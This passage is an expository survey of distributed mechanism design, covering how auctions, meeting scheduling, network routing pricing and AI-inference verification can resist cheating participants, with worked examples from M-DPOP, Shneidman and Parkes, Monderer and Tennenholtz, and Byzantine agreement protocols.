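*M-DPOP* (Petcu, Faltings and Parkes, 2008) applied the principle to problems such as scheduling thousands of meetings, in which each person cares about only a few. The programs form a tree. Each program sends its parent a table of the best value its branch can reach for each choice open to the programs above it. The decisions then pass back down the tree. To find what A owes, the others rerun the procedure, ignoring anything A sends. Each of them calculates its own loss from A's presence and reports it to a trusted bank, which adds up the losses. In the auction, B reports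 a loss of 8, and C and D report none.

Repeating the whole procedure for each player makes the work grow with the square of the number of players. Petcu and colleagues therefore reuse the tables from branches in which A has no part, since A could not have influenced them. In their meeting-scheduling experiments, this avoided up to 87% of the work on the extra problems. In less structured problems, it avoided almost all of that work when few decisions affected one another, but only about 20% when many did. The payments to the bank were a bigger drawback, taking as much as 35% of the total value in some problems.

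### Asking only about preferences

Under the information-revelation principle, players only answer questions about themselves and do no work for one another. Parkes and Shneidman prove that such a protocol is a faithful implementation if its outcome rule is strategyproof and the centre enforces consistency, meaning that each player's answers would all be honest for some single type. Every deviation then amounts to reporting a false type, which cannot make the player better off.

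An ascending auction is the standard example. The price rises, and each player keeps bidding as long as the price is no higher than its value and it isn't already winning. D stops at 3, C at 5 and B at 8, so A wins at about 8. The centre learns that A's value is at least 8, but not that it is 10. Here consistency means that players cannot withdraw bids or jump ahead of the current price. If they could, B could bid 6, raise its own bid to 50 so that A gives up, then withdraw the 50 just before the close and win with its bid of 6. No honest player of any type would bid like this, so the strategyproofness of the second-price rule does not protect against it.

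Large firms use a similar procedure to divide resources among their divisions. Head office announces prices, the divisions reply with the quantities they want, and the prices change until the plan is feasible. The divisions' replies only reveal information, but the divisions still need the right payments to reply honestly. *A Faithful Distributed Implementation of Dual Decomposition and Average Consensus Algorithms* (Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort, 2013) shows this with two producers who must together supply one unit of a good. Making a quantity x costs each producer x²/2, and both receive the market price.

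| | First producer makes | Price | First producer's profit | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reply honestly | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| First producer holds back | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 5/18 |

A consistency check would not catch the first producer, because an honest producer with costs of x² would give the same final reply. The problem is that paying everyone the market price is not strategyproof, so Tanaka and colleagues use Groves payments instead.

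The procedure only approaches the best plan and has to stop somewhere, and Groves payments calculated from an approximate optimum can leave some gain from lying. If the procedure stops when the total cost is provably within 1/n of the minimum, no player can gain more than 1/n by deviating. Tanaka and colleagues call this asymptotic incentive compatibility. It is enough if players won't cheat for very small sums.

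### Giving the same work to two players

The redundancy principle applies to calculations that do not depend on the preferences of the player who does them. The centre splits the work into pieces and gives each piece to at least two players. If their results differ, the centre does the calculation itself and punishes whoever was wrong with a fine or a period of exclusion. The protocol is a faithful implementation if the rule is strategyproof and the punishment exceeds any possible gain. As long as the others compute honestly, a player who returns a false result loses more than they gain, and strategyproofness ensures that they cannot gain by misreporting their type.

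A can even help calculate its own price. If A reports 0 and C reports 8, the centre redoes the calculation and finds that C is right, and any fine above 8 leaves A worse off than if it had told the truth. If the centre simply fined both players when their reports differed, A could threaten C by announcing that it would report 0, and C would have to do the same or share the fine.

Partition works only for mechanisms with VCG-style payments, because it depends on each player wanting to maximise the total value. It suits large allocation problems whose good solutions are hard to find but easy to compare. The other two principles work for any strategyproof rule. Asking about preferences suits cases where players mainly have to work out what they want, as in the firm, but the centre must still combine the answers. Duplication suits long calculations that anyone can do, such as searching one branch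 of a tree of possible allocations for 20 steps. It at least doubles the work, and it fails if both players with the same piece collude.

### Which outcomes are out of reach

By the revelation principle, these protocols can produce only outcomes that a strategyproof centralised mechanism could also produce. For example, no protocol can make it an ex post Nash equilibrium for the winner always to pay its full value, because A would understate its value of 10 if a centre used that payment rule.

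How much this rules out depends on what preferences the players may have. Petcu and colleagues cite a theorem that Roberts proved in 1979, which shows that if any preferences are possible, the only non-trivial strategyproof rules are those that maximise something like the total value, for instance with fixed weights for different players. In that case, a group that wanted the outcome best for its worst-off member could not rely on its members' self-interest to find it.

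### What the centre still does

In these theorems, the centre collects the types over trusted channels and enforces the outcome. The redundancy principle also requires the centre to be able to do any disputed calculation, so it saves the centre work only if disputes are rare.

Petcu and colleagues reduce the centre to a bank that collects payments, but they have to assume that players cannot take part under several names. They also assume that disaster follows if players act on different decisions, so nobody holds out against the result. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (Zhong and Angeli, 2025) keeps a centre that selects the outcomes and calculates the payments. The players run one optimisation for the whole group and one with each player left out in turn, then submit the results. The centre takes the median, so a single false submission has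 limited effect.

### Players who don't care and players who expect the worst

The partition principle depends on indifferent players following the program. B, C and D determine A's price, and none of them gains from getting it right. If B reports a loss of 9 to the bank instead of 8, A pays 1 more and B loses nothing. Petcu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that players are "rational but helpful". That assumption is reasonable for colleagues arranging meetings, but less so for competitors, who may want a rival to pay more.

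Zhong and Angeli consider players who want to harm others as well as help themselves. To limit the damage, the centre filters the information it uses to calculate payments. Their guarantee is only asymptotic, and it covers a player who enters a false cost function and then runs the algorithm correctly, but not one who alters the algorithm.

A mechanism can also have several equilibria, and players may not settle on the one where they compute honestly. Suppose A and C both calculate A's price, and each expects the other to report 0. A pays nothing if it reports 0 and pays 8 if it reports 8. C gains nothing by telling the truth, since its utility is 0 either way. Both therefore report 0 without needing an agreement, and the centre sees no dispute to investigate.

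Parkes and Shneidman expect ready-made software to steer players towards the honest equilibrium, but they also suggest that the centre check some results on which the players agree. If it checks one in ten, A gains 8 nine times out of ten and pays the fine otherwise, so the fine must exceed 72. The calculation is the same in *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025), a study of a network whose members store data and audit one another. There too, everyone could store nothing and approve everyone else. An auditor who approves without looking earns a reward r, unless a check on the report, which happens with probability p, brings a penalty t instead. Universal dishonesty stops being an equilibrium when

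t > r(1 − p)/p

Under some further conditions, honesty is the only equilibrium left.

### When computing costs something

Parkes and Shneidman point to a contradiction in their own assumptions. If computing were free, the centre would have no reason to hand it over to the players, and if it isn't free, an indifferent player has no reason to do it. They leave the problem to later work. Suppose working out A's price costs D 0.1. D gets nothing from the auction either way, so it will prefer to skip the work.

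*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) develops a version of game theory in which each player chooses a program, and the player's utility depends on both the outcome and the computation the program uses. In the first example, a single player wins 2 dollars for correctly deciding whether a large number is prime, loses 1,000 dollars for a wrong answer, and gets 1 dollar for declining. In standard theory, the best choice is to work out the answer however long the number is, but most people would decline once the calculation took too much effort. Accounting for computation can also leave a game without an equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has none if players lose utility for the extra computation needed to choose at random rather than always play the same move.

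The revelation principle fails too. Halpern and Pass describe two players who each hold a long string of bits. The strings are either identical or differ in all but at most k places. Each player wants to know which, but only if it can find out by sending fewer than k + 2 bits. A centre that asks each player for its first k + 1 bits can tell them, because two different strings must differ somewhere among those bits. A centre that asks for the whole string gets no honest reports, since each player would have to send more bits than the answer is worth to it. The limit on what players can achieve without a centre therefore holds only if reporting a type takes little effort.

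Costs can also help the designer. A player can download the suggested program for free but must pay a programmer to change it, so a small gain from cheating may not be worth the trouble. This supports Parkes and Shneidman's confidence in ready-made software, but only against cheating that takes effort, and skipping a calculation takes very little.

Designers of blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by many computers without a central operator, face this problem when they pay some participants to check others' work. Checking is expensive when the work is training or running an AI model. A theorem in *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) covers the case where a checker can report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking has a cost. In that case, no system of rewards has an equilibrium in which the worker and the checker are both honest for certain. If the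 worker never cheats, the checker does best to report "success" without looking, and the worker can then cheat undetected. In practice, either side may therefore cheat some of the time.

Challengers earn nothing from checking when all the results are correct, so they will stop. This weakens a common argument for relying on them. In *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025), for example, workers post a deposit that they lose if somebody proves them wrong, and correct work is supposed to be an equilibrium because every false result offers a challenger a profit.

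Zhao and colleagues plant marked items among the work at a known rate, so that there is always something to find, and pay checkers for reporting them. No trusted party knows which results are correct, so the payments depend on how the checkers' reports compare. If the other checkers are honest, a checker who does the work at least covers its costs on average, and one who doesn't can't expect to make money. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, though not necessarily the only one.

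Another approach is to require evidence of the work. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a network that runs language models and asks checkers to repeat part of the calculation. Each checker first sends a commitment, a cryptographic message that fixes its result without showing it, and only afterward learns which randomly chosen parts it must reveal. A checker that skipped the calculation has almost no chance of producing them. The checks also look the same as ordinary requests, so a participant can't do only the work that will be checked.

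A cryptographic proof that the result is correct would make repeating the work unnecessary, but according to *Game of Coding* (2026), producing the proof can take more work than the computation itself, even for moderately sized computations. The framework in that paper is closer to the redundancy principle. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a framework in which several participants do the same calculation, and a central program accepts and pays for only results that are within a set distance of one another. A participant who wants to distort the result must therefore weigh a larger distortion against the risk of not being paid. Researchers have used this approach to check the training of small models.

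Penalties also become less effective when the same player does the work repeatedly. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies companies that run AI models for customers and put down a deposit S. A checker repeats each calculation with probability c, and a company caught using a cheaper model loses a fraction α of its deposit. If cheating saves Δ each time, the usual test for security is cαS ≥ Δ.

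Suppose the checker repeats 1% of the calculations, the penalty is 20% of the deposit, and cheating saves 1. A deposit of 500 just passes, because the expected penalty is 1. The first time the checker catches the company, the deposit falls to 400 and the expected penalty to 0.8, while cheating still saves 1. From then on, cheating pays. To remove the gain from constant cheating, the deposit must satisfy

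cαS ≥ Δ(1 + δcα/(1 − δ))

where δ is roughly the chance that the company is still in business in the next round. With δ at 0.95, the deposit has to be about 4% larger, but with δ at 0.999 it has to be three times as large. Taking the whole deposit at the first offence would also solve the problem.

Shang and colleagues found that three such services, including VeriLLM, pass the usual test but fail the repeated one. A company that cheats would earn 1.5–8% more than an honest one. They propose checking companies with a bad record more often, punishing them more heavily and releasing deposits gradually. In their simulations, this cut the profit from cheating by 31–54%.

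## Networks in which rivals relay each other's messages

Parkes and Shneidman's theorems assume that every player can reach the centre through a channel that rivals cannot interfere with. Apt and colleagues achieve something similar by sending all messages through registries, which they assume are secure. Many networks offer neither, so a bid has to travel through the machines of other bidders, who may read, drop or change it. The protocol must then give them a reason to pass it on unaltered.

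### Splitting a bid between two routes

Monderer and Tennenholtz keep a trusted centre that computes the outcome and study only how the bids can reach it. Their network must be 2-connected, meaning it stays connected if any single machine fails, so every player has two routes to the centre that share no machine along the way.

Suppose all values are whole numbers from 0 to 15, so four binary digits can express each one. A's value is 10, or 1010 in binary. A's program draws four random digits, say 0110, and combines the two strings with the exclusive-or operation, which gives 0 where the digits agree and 1 where they differ. The result is 1100. A sends 0110 by one route and 1100 by the other, and the centre combines them in the same way to recover 1010.

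A relay that holds only one of the strings learns nothing about the bid, because each string on its own is completely random, but it can still alter the bid. If B is on the first route and flips the first digit, the centre receives 1110 and 1100 and reads A's bid as 0010, which is 2. If A had bid 2, the same flip would have raised the bid to 10. When all 16 values are equally likely, the altered bid is also equally likely to be any of them, so B gains nothing on average. Dropping the string doesn't help either, because the centre cancels the auction if the messages it receives don't fit the protocol, and then everyone gets 0.

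The argument fails if some values are more common than others. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, each player has a high value with probability 3/4 and a low value otherwise. If a single binary digit stands for the value, a relay that replaces it with a random digit cuts a rival's chance of bidding high from 3/4 to 1/2. Using two digits solves this, with 00 for the low value and 01, 10 and 11 all standing for the high one. A player with a high value picks one of the three at random. A scrambled string then means "high" with probability 3/4, the same as an unaltered one. With such encodings, any outcome that an ordinary mechanism can produce in equilibrium is also possible on any 2-connected network.

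This equilibrium is weaker than an ex post Nash equilibrium, because B is indifferent only because it doesn't know A's value. If B knew that A had bid 10, it would flip the first digit and win the item for 5. The designer must also know how likely each value is in order to choose the encoding.

If B and C are on A's two routes and compare strings, they can read A's bid and replace it with any other bid. Monderer and Tennenholtz therefore propose a protocol for ring-shaped networks that is meant to withstand coalitions. The centre sends A a random key round one side of the ring. A combines the key with its bid and returns the result round the other side. A then splits the key into two strings and sends one each way. The centre decodes the bid and checks that the two strings recombine into the key. If they don't, it makes every player pay.

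Suppose B and C are A's neighbours on the ring, so that B sees the key and C sees the encrypted bid. They can communicate on the ring only through A or the centre, and either would notice. But if they can telephone each other, B can tell C the key, and C can replace A's encrypted bid with an encrypted 0. The final check still succeeds because nobody has tampered with the key.

### Networks that charge for carrying traffic

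Shneidman and Parkes also have the players do the mechanism's calculations. Their example is the internet routing protocol of Feigenbaum and colleagues, in which separately run networks calculate the VCG prices for carrying one another's traffic, but nothing ensures that they calculate them honestly.

People rewrite network software for their own benefit. Shneidman's *Rationally Motivated Failure in Distributed Systems* (2008) describes an experiment in which changing between 11 and 45 lines of code made a computer acknowledge data too early, so that the sender transmitted faster than was fair to other users. Some users of SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search for extraterrestrial life, uploaded junk results to climb its ranking. Once one of them had altered the program, others could download the altered version. Ready-made software is therefore a weaker safeguard than it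 seems, since only one player has to do the work of altering it.

Shneidman and Parkes illustrate the pricing with a small example in which the letters stand for networks, not for the four bidders. Traffic from X to Z can go through D and C, which each have a cost of 1 per packet, or through A, which has a cost of 5. If senders paid each network the cost it declared, C could gain by declaring 5 instead of 1. Traffic from X would move to A, raising the true cost of its route from 2 to 5, but traffic from D to Z would still go through C, which would receive 5 for every packet that cost it 1.

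VCG prices remove this temptation. C receives its declared cost plus the amount its presence saves, here 1 + (5 − 2) = 4 per packet. If C declares 2 or 3, the price stays at 4. If it declares 5, it loses the traffic and a profit of 3 per packet.

Each network keeps a list of everyone's declared costs, a table of the cheapest routes from itself, and a table of the prices it owes for using them. In the first phase, the networks spread the declared costs. In the second, neighbours exchange their routing and pricing tables and update them until nothing changes. Traffic then begins, and each network adds up what it owes and reports the total to a bank.

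X therefore calculates the prices it has to pay. The original rules prevent a network from raising its own income by tampering with price messages, but nothing prevents X from recording that it owes C 1 instead of 4. X can also change the messages it relays for its neighbours, including their reports to the bank.

### Neighbours as checkers

In Shneidman and Parkes's extension, all the neighbours of a network X check its work. X must forward every table update it receives to all its neighbours, and each of them repeats X's calculations. When the messages stop, the bank asks X and its checkers for a hash of X's routing table, a short string computed from the table that almost certainly changes if any entry does. It then does the same for the pricing table. If the hashes match for every network, the bank lets traffic begin. Otherwise, all the networks must repeat the phase.

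X can't fool all its checkers about a route, because one of its neighbours is on the true cheapest route and already knows what it costs. Prices are harder to check, since a neighbour has no independent knowledge of what X should owe. If D sends X a price and X passes a different one to A, D's copy of X's table differs from A's, and the bank sees the difference. X could instead invent a message from D, so each price carries an identity tag naming the neighbour whose message last changed it. The false price would carry D's tag in A's copy, but D knows it sent no such message, so D's own copy doesn't match.

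The checkers have no reason to cover for X, because a lower bill for X doesn't benefit them. A checker that reports a false hash only causes a restart. Shneidman and Parkes assume that every network badly wants the phase to finish, so a restart hurts a network more than any false price could help it. Once traffic is flowing, the bank instead fines a cheat slightly more than the cheat tried to gain. This fine is enough only if the bank always catches the cheat. Messages to the bank also pass through rivals, so the networks sign them and the bank acknowledges them.

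A restart punishes everyone and does not identify the culprit. A network that prefers the existing arrangements could cause restarts indefinitely, and the proof rules this out only by assumption. Shneidman and Parkes acknowledge that some companies accept a short-term loss to drive out competitors, and that the system could mistake a crash or a lost message for cheating. The bank doesn't compute routes or prices, but it can stop the whole system. Shneidman and Parkes leave open how the networks could run the bank themselves.

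The checks also fail if X colludes with one neighbour. Suppose D sends X a message that falsely puts C's price at 1, and X forwards it unchanged to its other neighbours. Unless one of them also hears from D directly, all the copies of X's table agree, and the entry correctly carries D's tag. D keeps the true price in its own table, so D's checkers find nothing wrong either. X saves 3 on each packet at C's expense and can share the savings with D.

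### Proving that no combination of lies pays

A protocol that is communication compatible and algorithm compatible protects against a player that either forwards or calculates falsely, but perhaps not against one that does both. For example, X might alter a message and then miscalculate its table to match. Shneidman and Parkes therefore use stronger versions of the two properties, which assume that the other players follow the protocol. Under strong communication compatibility, a player cannot gain by departing from the prescribed forwarding, whatever it calculates or reports about itself. Under strong algorithm compatibility, it cannot gain by departing from the prescribed calculations, whatever it forwards or reports about itself.

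If a protocol has both properties and the corresponding centralised mechanism is strategyproof, the protocol is a faithful implementation. The proof considers one player while the others follow the protocol. Given the two strong properties, this player can do no better than to forward and calculate honestly. It can then only lie about its type, which has the same effect as lying to a trusted centre, and it gains nothing from that because the mechanism is strategyproof. This step only works if the player tells everyone the same lie. The routing protocol meets this condition by making all the networks agree on the list of declared costs before they calculate anything.

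Checking every combination of lies can still be a lot of work. In the second phase alone, Shneidman and Parkes list four kinds of manipulation: tampering with routing messages, tampering with price messages, miscalculating routes and miscalculating prices. These can be used alone or together in 15 ways. If a protocol had three phases with four manipulations each, a single proof for the whole protocol would have to cover 4,095 combinations, but separate proofs for each phase would cover only 45 in total. Separate proofs are enough because the bank certifies each phase's result before the next begins, so a lie in one phase cannot help a lie in another. Each checkpoint requires extra messages.

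### Scheduling meetings in a tree

M-DPOP, a protocol by Petcu and colleagues, applies the partition principle, under which no player can influence the calculation of their own charge. Players who care about the same decision can talk to each other directly, but they learn about everyone else only through other players.

In one of their worked examples, three players disagree about a decision with three options. Suppose P, Q and R are choosing a meeting time and value the options as follows.

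| | 9:00 | 11:00 | 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Q | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| R | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 15 | 15 |

P, at the top of the tree, adds its own row to the rows Q and R send, finds that 11:00 and 14:00 tie, and announces 14:00. In a larger problem, Q's table would cover its whole branch, so Q could lie about its colleagues' preferences as well as its own, and P could announce the wrong time.

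The payments remove P's motive to falsify Q's row. Without P, Q and R would choose 9:00, which is worth 11 to them, while 14:00 is worth only 9, so P owes 2. The bank calculates this by adding the losses that Q and R report separately. Q reports a loss of −1, because P's presence raised its value from 5 to 6, and R reports a loss of 3. Q also owes 2, and R owes nothing. Whatever time the group chooses, P ends up with the total value minus 11, so falsifying Q's row to get a worse time would leave P worse off.

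P may also be the only link between two groups. The other protocols described so far would fail in this case because they need a second route, but this one still works. Without P, neither group's decisions affect the other, so each can solve its own part of the problem and report its losses to the bank.

To build the tree, the programs pass a token from neighbour to neighbour, and the token turns back when it reaches a dead end. Any two decisions that directly affect each other end up on the same branch, so the programs can work on separate branches in parallel. When the others rebuild the tree without P, they keep as much of it as they can. A branch that does not involve P sends a short notice that its earlier table is still valid.

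The number of tables grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, but each table can become huge. If each meeting has eight possible times, a table that depends on two other meetings has 64 entries, and one that depends on six has 262,144.

Petcu and colleagues tested the protocol in a simulator on a laptop. They generated scheduling problems for organisations of 10 to 100 people, with about 70% of meetings inside a department and 30% between a department and the one above or below it. Each person attended one to five meetings and had a random value between 0 and 10 for each possible time. They averaged the results over 100 problems of each size. When the programs reused earlier tables, the number of messages grew only slightly faster than the number of people, and for 100 people it was almost ten times smaller than without reuse. The saving of up to 87% comes from these tests.

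The less structured problems were auctions of 50 goods with 5 to 40 bidders, each of whom wanted a random set of three. Any two bidders want a good in common about 17% of the time, so each bidder conflicts with fewer than one rival on average when there are 5 bidders and with nearly seven when there are 40. So many conflicts turn the tree into nearly a single chain, and removing a player near the bottom invalidates most of the tables above it. The share of reusable work therefore fell to about 20% with 40 bidders. The experiments measure only how much work the protocol takes, so the claim that players won't cheat depends on the proof.

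In the meeting example, the bank keeps 4 of the total value of 15. *BB-M-DPOP* (2007) describes a way to return some of this money without giving anyone a reason to cheat. In problems with more than 10 players, it always returned over 80% of the payments, and sometimes all. A second version always returns all the payments, but it limits each player's influence to part of the problem, so the group may no longer reach the best decision.

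The players still have to trust the bank and their private lines to it. They also need a bulletin board or something similar to find out who else cares about a decision. A player needs only one colluding partner to cheat the bank. If R reports a loss of 1 instead of 3, P owes nothing, and P and R can share the saving of 2. Q saw R's true figures when Q and R repeated the calculation without P, but the bank never asks Q about them.

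Peng, Yang and colleagues, in *Resisting Three-Dimensional Manipulations in Distributed Wireless Spectrum Auctions*, use the same kind of tree to allocate radio channels, which several buyers can share if their signals don't interfere. Because the tables grow quickly, this method suits only markets with few conflicts. They add a mechanism that needs less computation but produces a less valuable allocation. Both mechanisms rely on an outside clearing service for payments and assume no collusion.

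### Selling through a chain of buyers

On a social network, a seller may know only a few buyers, who have no reason to tell their friends about a sale because doing so would create competition for themselves. In *Distributed Mechanism Design in Social Networks*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2023) solve this by letting buyers resell the item to people they invite.

Suppose the seller knows only C and D, and C knows A and B. News of the sale spreads outwards, and each buyer then passes back only the highest of its own bid and those it has received. C therefore sends 10 and D sends 3. The seller can't tell that the 10 comes from A, or that A exists. Each holder of the item then runs a second-price auction among the buyers it invited, and may not sell for less than it paid.

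| Sale | Bids that the holder sees | Price | Holder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller to C | 10 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C to A | 10 and 8 | 8 | 5 |

A keeps the item and gains 2. If C had invited nobody, it would have bought the item for 3 and gained only 2. The seller never receives less than it would in a second-price auction among the buyers it knows. But the item doesn't always go to the player who values it most. If C valued the item at 9, C would keep it, because it could sell it to A for only 8.

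C could gain by exaggerating what it paid, since that raises the minimum price for A. Liu and colleagues therefore record every purchase price on a distributed ledger that all the buyers can read. The buyers have to trust this ledger, although Liu and colleagues describe the auction as needing no trusted third party.

The proof that following the protocol is an ex post Nash equilibrium covers false bids and missing invitations, then messages sent to the wrong people, and then false totals, each time assuming that the buyer is otherwise honest. This leaves out combinations of lies, which Shneidman and Parkes's strong properties cover. The proof also leaves out a holder who misstates the bids in its own auction. C could tell A that somebody else bid 9.9, and the ledger would simply record that A paid 9.9.

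Colluding buyers can also cheat C. If B agrees to bid 6, A gets the item for 6 instead of 8, and the two can share the saving of 2. B can't bid as low as 5, because C would then keep the item. The same collusion would be possible if a trusted centre ran the auction.

### Using only what neighbours can check

In the LOCAL model of distributed computing, machines on a network work in rounds and can exchange messages of any size with their neighbours in each round. An algorithm is fast if it needs few rounds, which means each machine's result depends only on what is close to it. VCG is slow by this measure because the best overall decision can depend on players at the far end of the network.

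*Designing Local Distributed Mechanisms*, by Hirvonen and Ranjbaran, deals with conflicts between neighbours, such as radio transmitters that can't operate at the same time. Each player bids to be active. A player who outbids all its neighbours becomes active, its neighbours drop out, and the rest repeat the process. An active player pays the lowest bid with which it would still have been chosen. Since raising a bid never makes a player lose its place, this payment rule makes the mechanism strategyproof if the players can trust the machines that run it. The total value is at least 1/Δ of the best possible, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours that any player has.

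Hirvonen and Ranjbaran then let the players run the algorithm and prove that following it is an ex post Nash equilibrium. This works because players make every decision by comparing themselves with their direct neighbours. A player might gain if one neighbour rather than another won a tie, so neighbouring programs break ties using random strings that they send each other at the same moment. Each program takes the exclusive-or of the string it drew and the one it received. Neither can control the result unless it sees the other's string before sending its own. When no player has more than a fixed number of neighbours, the number of rounds grows with the number of possible bids multiplied by the logarithm of the number of players.

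They also prove that a large class of mechanisms, including VCG, cannot work in this setting, because a player can tell its neighbours different things about the rest of the network. Suppose A is in conflict with C and D, who are connected only to A. A's value is 10, C's is 5 and D's is 3. A's value exceeds the other two combined, so A becomes active and owes 8. But A can tell C that A's other neighbour has a value of 0, and tell D that A's other neighbour has a value of 2. Both then believe that A owes 5. Because C and D can't compare what they heard, A pays 3 too little.

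M-DPOP avoids this problem because C and D would report losses of 5 and 3 directly to the bank, which would add them up. Hirvonen and Ranjbaran's mechanism instead charges A 5, because A would have lost its place with any bid below 5, and C can check that without knowing anything about D. However, this mechanism sometimes produces a worse allocation. If C and D valued being active at 8 and 7, activating both would be best, but A would still win with its bid of 10.

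The players still need an outside body to collect the payments and to punish any player whose neighbours can prove the player cheated. A player's neighbours must also all see the same payment. Here too, a neighbour can help a player cheat. In the example, only C can tell that A owes 5. If C keeps quiet, A can announce a payment of 3, which D has no reason to dispute, and share the saving of 2 with C.

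## What the broadcast channel must guarantee

The player processes that Apt and colleagues built all reach the same result because secure registries give every process the same types. Without the registries, A would send its bid to B, C and D in three separate messages, and nothing would ensure that the messages contained the same bid. The instruction to "broadcast your type" therefore assumes a channel with the four guarantees an auction needs. A channel can provide some of them without the others.

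| Guarantee | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Everyone receives the same message | A sends 10 to B and C but 7 to D. B and C compute that A wins at 8, and D computes that B wins at 7 |
| Every message arrives | B's bid reaches nobody, and A pays 5 instead of 8 |
| Nobody reads the others' bids before fixing its own | B reads A's 10 and bids 9.9, and A pays 9.9 |
| Everyone knows when bidding has closed | C counts a last-second bid of 8 from B and D does not. C computes a price of 8, D a price of 5 |

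### Different bids for different players

Computer scientists call A's behaviour in the first row equivocation: sending different versions of what should be one message. A can profit from it if the players use the policing variant of the platform, where they rerun the auction without anyone whose tax scheme differs from theirs. If A sends D a bid of 7, the schemes of A, B and C match and D's does not, although D computed correctly from the bids it received. Excluding D, an honest player, raises A's refund from 1.25 to 1.67, a gain of 0.42, just as if D had crashed.

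*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) poses the problem in a form that fits an auction. Each processor holds a private value that all the others must learn, and faulty processors may lie. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) reduces this to one sender at a time. All honest receivers must use the same value, and if the sender is honest, that must be the value it sent.

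When at most one of the four players lies, one extra round of messages is enough for the honest players to agree on each bid. A sends its bid to B, C and D. Each of them tells the other two what it received and then takes the median of the three numbers it has. If A sent 10, 10 and 7, B, C and D all hold those three numbers and use 10. If A sent 10, 9 and 7, they all use 9. A lying receiver can't change the bid the others use either. If A sends 10 to everyone and D claims to have received 0, B and C each hold 10, 10 and 0 and still use 10. Each bid takes 9 messages instead of 3, so the auction takes 36 instead of 12.

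With three players, no method works. Suppose D isn't taking part, A sends 10 to B, and C tells B that A sent it 7. Either A or C is lying, but B can't tell which. B must use 10 if C is lying, so it has to use 10 whenever A sends it 10. By the same reasoning, C has to use 7 whenever A sends it 7. If A lies by sending 10 to B and 7 to C, they therefore use different bids.

In general, coping with m liars takes at least 3m + 1 players. If six players could cope with two liars, three players could cope with one by each playing the parts of two of the six, but three players cannot cope with one liar. Lamport and colleagues also show that the minimum is no lower if the players only have to agree on roughly the same value.

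Their method assumes that messages between any two players arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that it can tell when a message is missing. The first assumption fails if B's bid travels through A's machine, because A could alter it. The bound counts everyone who departs from the protocol, for whatever reason. An ex post Nash equilibrium only has to hold against one such player at a time, so four players are enough. Protecting the auction against coalitions takes more players.

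### Signed bids

A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and that nobody has changed it since. If A signs both 10 and 7, anyone who sees both messages can prove that A equivocated. Signatures also prevent C from inventing a bid that A never sent. With signatures and a limit on how long messages take, the honest players can agree no matter how many of the others lie.

Dolev and Strong devised the standard protocol. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, explains it by starting with a simpler version that fails. Suppose at most one player lies. In round one, A signs its bid and sends it to everyone, and in round two everyone forwards what they received. A player that has seen exactly one bid from A uses it, and otherwise uses a default such as 0. A can break this by sending nothing in round one and sending its signed bid of 10 to D alone at the end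 of round two. D computes that A wins and pays 8. B and C have seen no bid from A, so they compute that B wins and pays 5, and D has no round left in which to tell them about A's bid.

In round k of Dolev and Strong's protocol, a player accepts a bid only if it carries the signatures of k different players, starting with the bidder's. The player then adds its own signature and sends the bid to everyone in the next round. With at most t liars, the protocol runs for t + 1 rounds.

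Suppose A and B are both lying, so there are three rounds, and they want D to count A's bid while C does not.

- In round one, A signs 10 and shows it only to B.
- If B adds its signature and sends the bid to D in round two, D accepts it, signs it and sends it on. C receives it in round three with three signatures and accepts it too.
- If B waits until round three, the bid has only two signatures and D rejects it. The third would have to come from C or D, and an honest player who signs a bid sends it to everyone.

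Each player forwards at most two different bids from A, because two are enough to make everyone use the default. If A equivocates, it then loses the item and its gain of 2.

Dolev and Strong prove in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than t + 1 rounds. A player that rejects a late bid cannot later prove to an outsider when the bid arrived, so a seller who was offline during the auction can rely on the players' account only if fewer than half of them lie. All four players also broadcast at the same time. *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* proves that when even two such broadcasts run in parallel with the same keys, no protocol of this kind tolerates a third or more liars, which is no better than having no signatures. Players can avoid this by signing each bid together with a label unique to its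 broadcast, so that nobody can reuse the signature in another broadcast.

### Waiting for a message that may not come

Both protocols work in rounds, so a player must know when to stop waiting. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that if messages can take any length of time, every protocol for agreeing on a yes-or-no value might run for ever, even if only one process is faulty. Whether B bid in time is a yes-or-no value, and when B's process is silent, the others cannot tell whether it has crashed or is slow.

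The auction platform guarantees only that messages arrive eventually, so its registries apply a deadline to deal with crashes. Using a deadline means assuming that a message that has not arrived within some time Δ was never sent. If Δ is two seconds, Dolev and Strong's protocol with up to two liars takes six seconds. If the network is sometimes slower than Δ, honest players can reject each other's messages and end up with different results.

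Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1984), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied a weaker assumption, which many blockchains now use. In its most common form, the limit Δ holds only from some moment that nobody knows in advance. Protocols designed for these conditions may stall before then, but they never let honest players reach different results, provided fewer than a certain fraction of players are faulty.

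That is less than an auction needs, because all the players can agree on a list that lacks B's bid. In *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains*, Alpos, Heimbach and colleagues (2026) therefore assume a known limit on message delays, since otherwise an honest bid might not arrive before the deadline. Even then, the deadline is not quite exact. In their protocol, an honest bidder must allow for both the time its bid takes to spread and the differences between clocks, while a cheat with a direct connection must allow only for the clocks. Suppose bids spread within 2 seconds and clocks differ by at most half a second. An honest bid is then safe if sent 2.5 seconds before the close, and a cheat's bid may still count if sent half a second after the close.

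### Bidding last

In a single Vickrey auction between players who know their own values, reading the other bids mainly lets a loser push up the winner's price. The damage is much worse when the item has the same value for everyone and that value keeps changing, as with a token that trades on an exchange.

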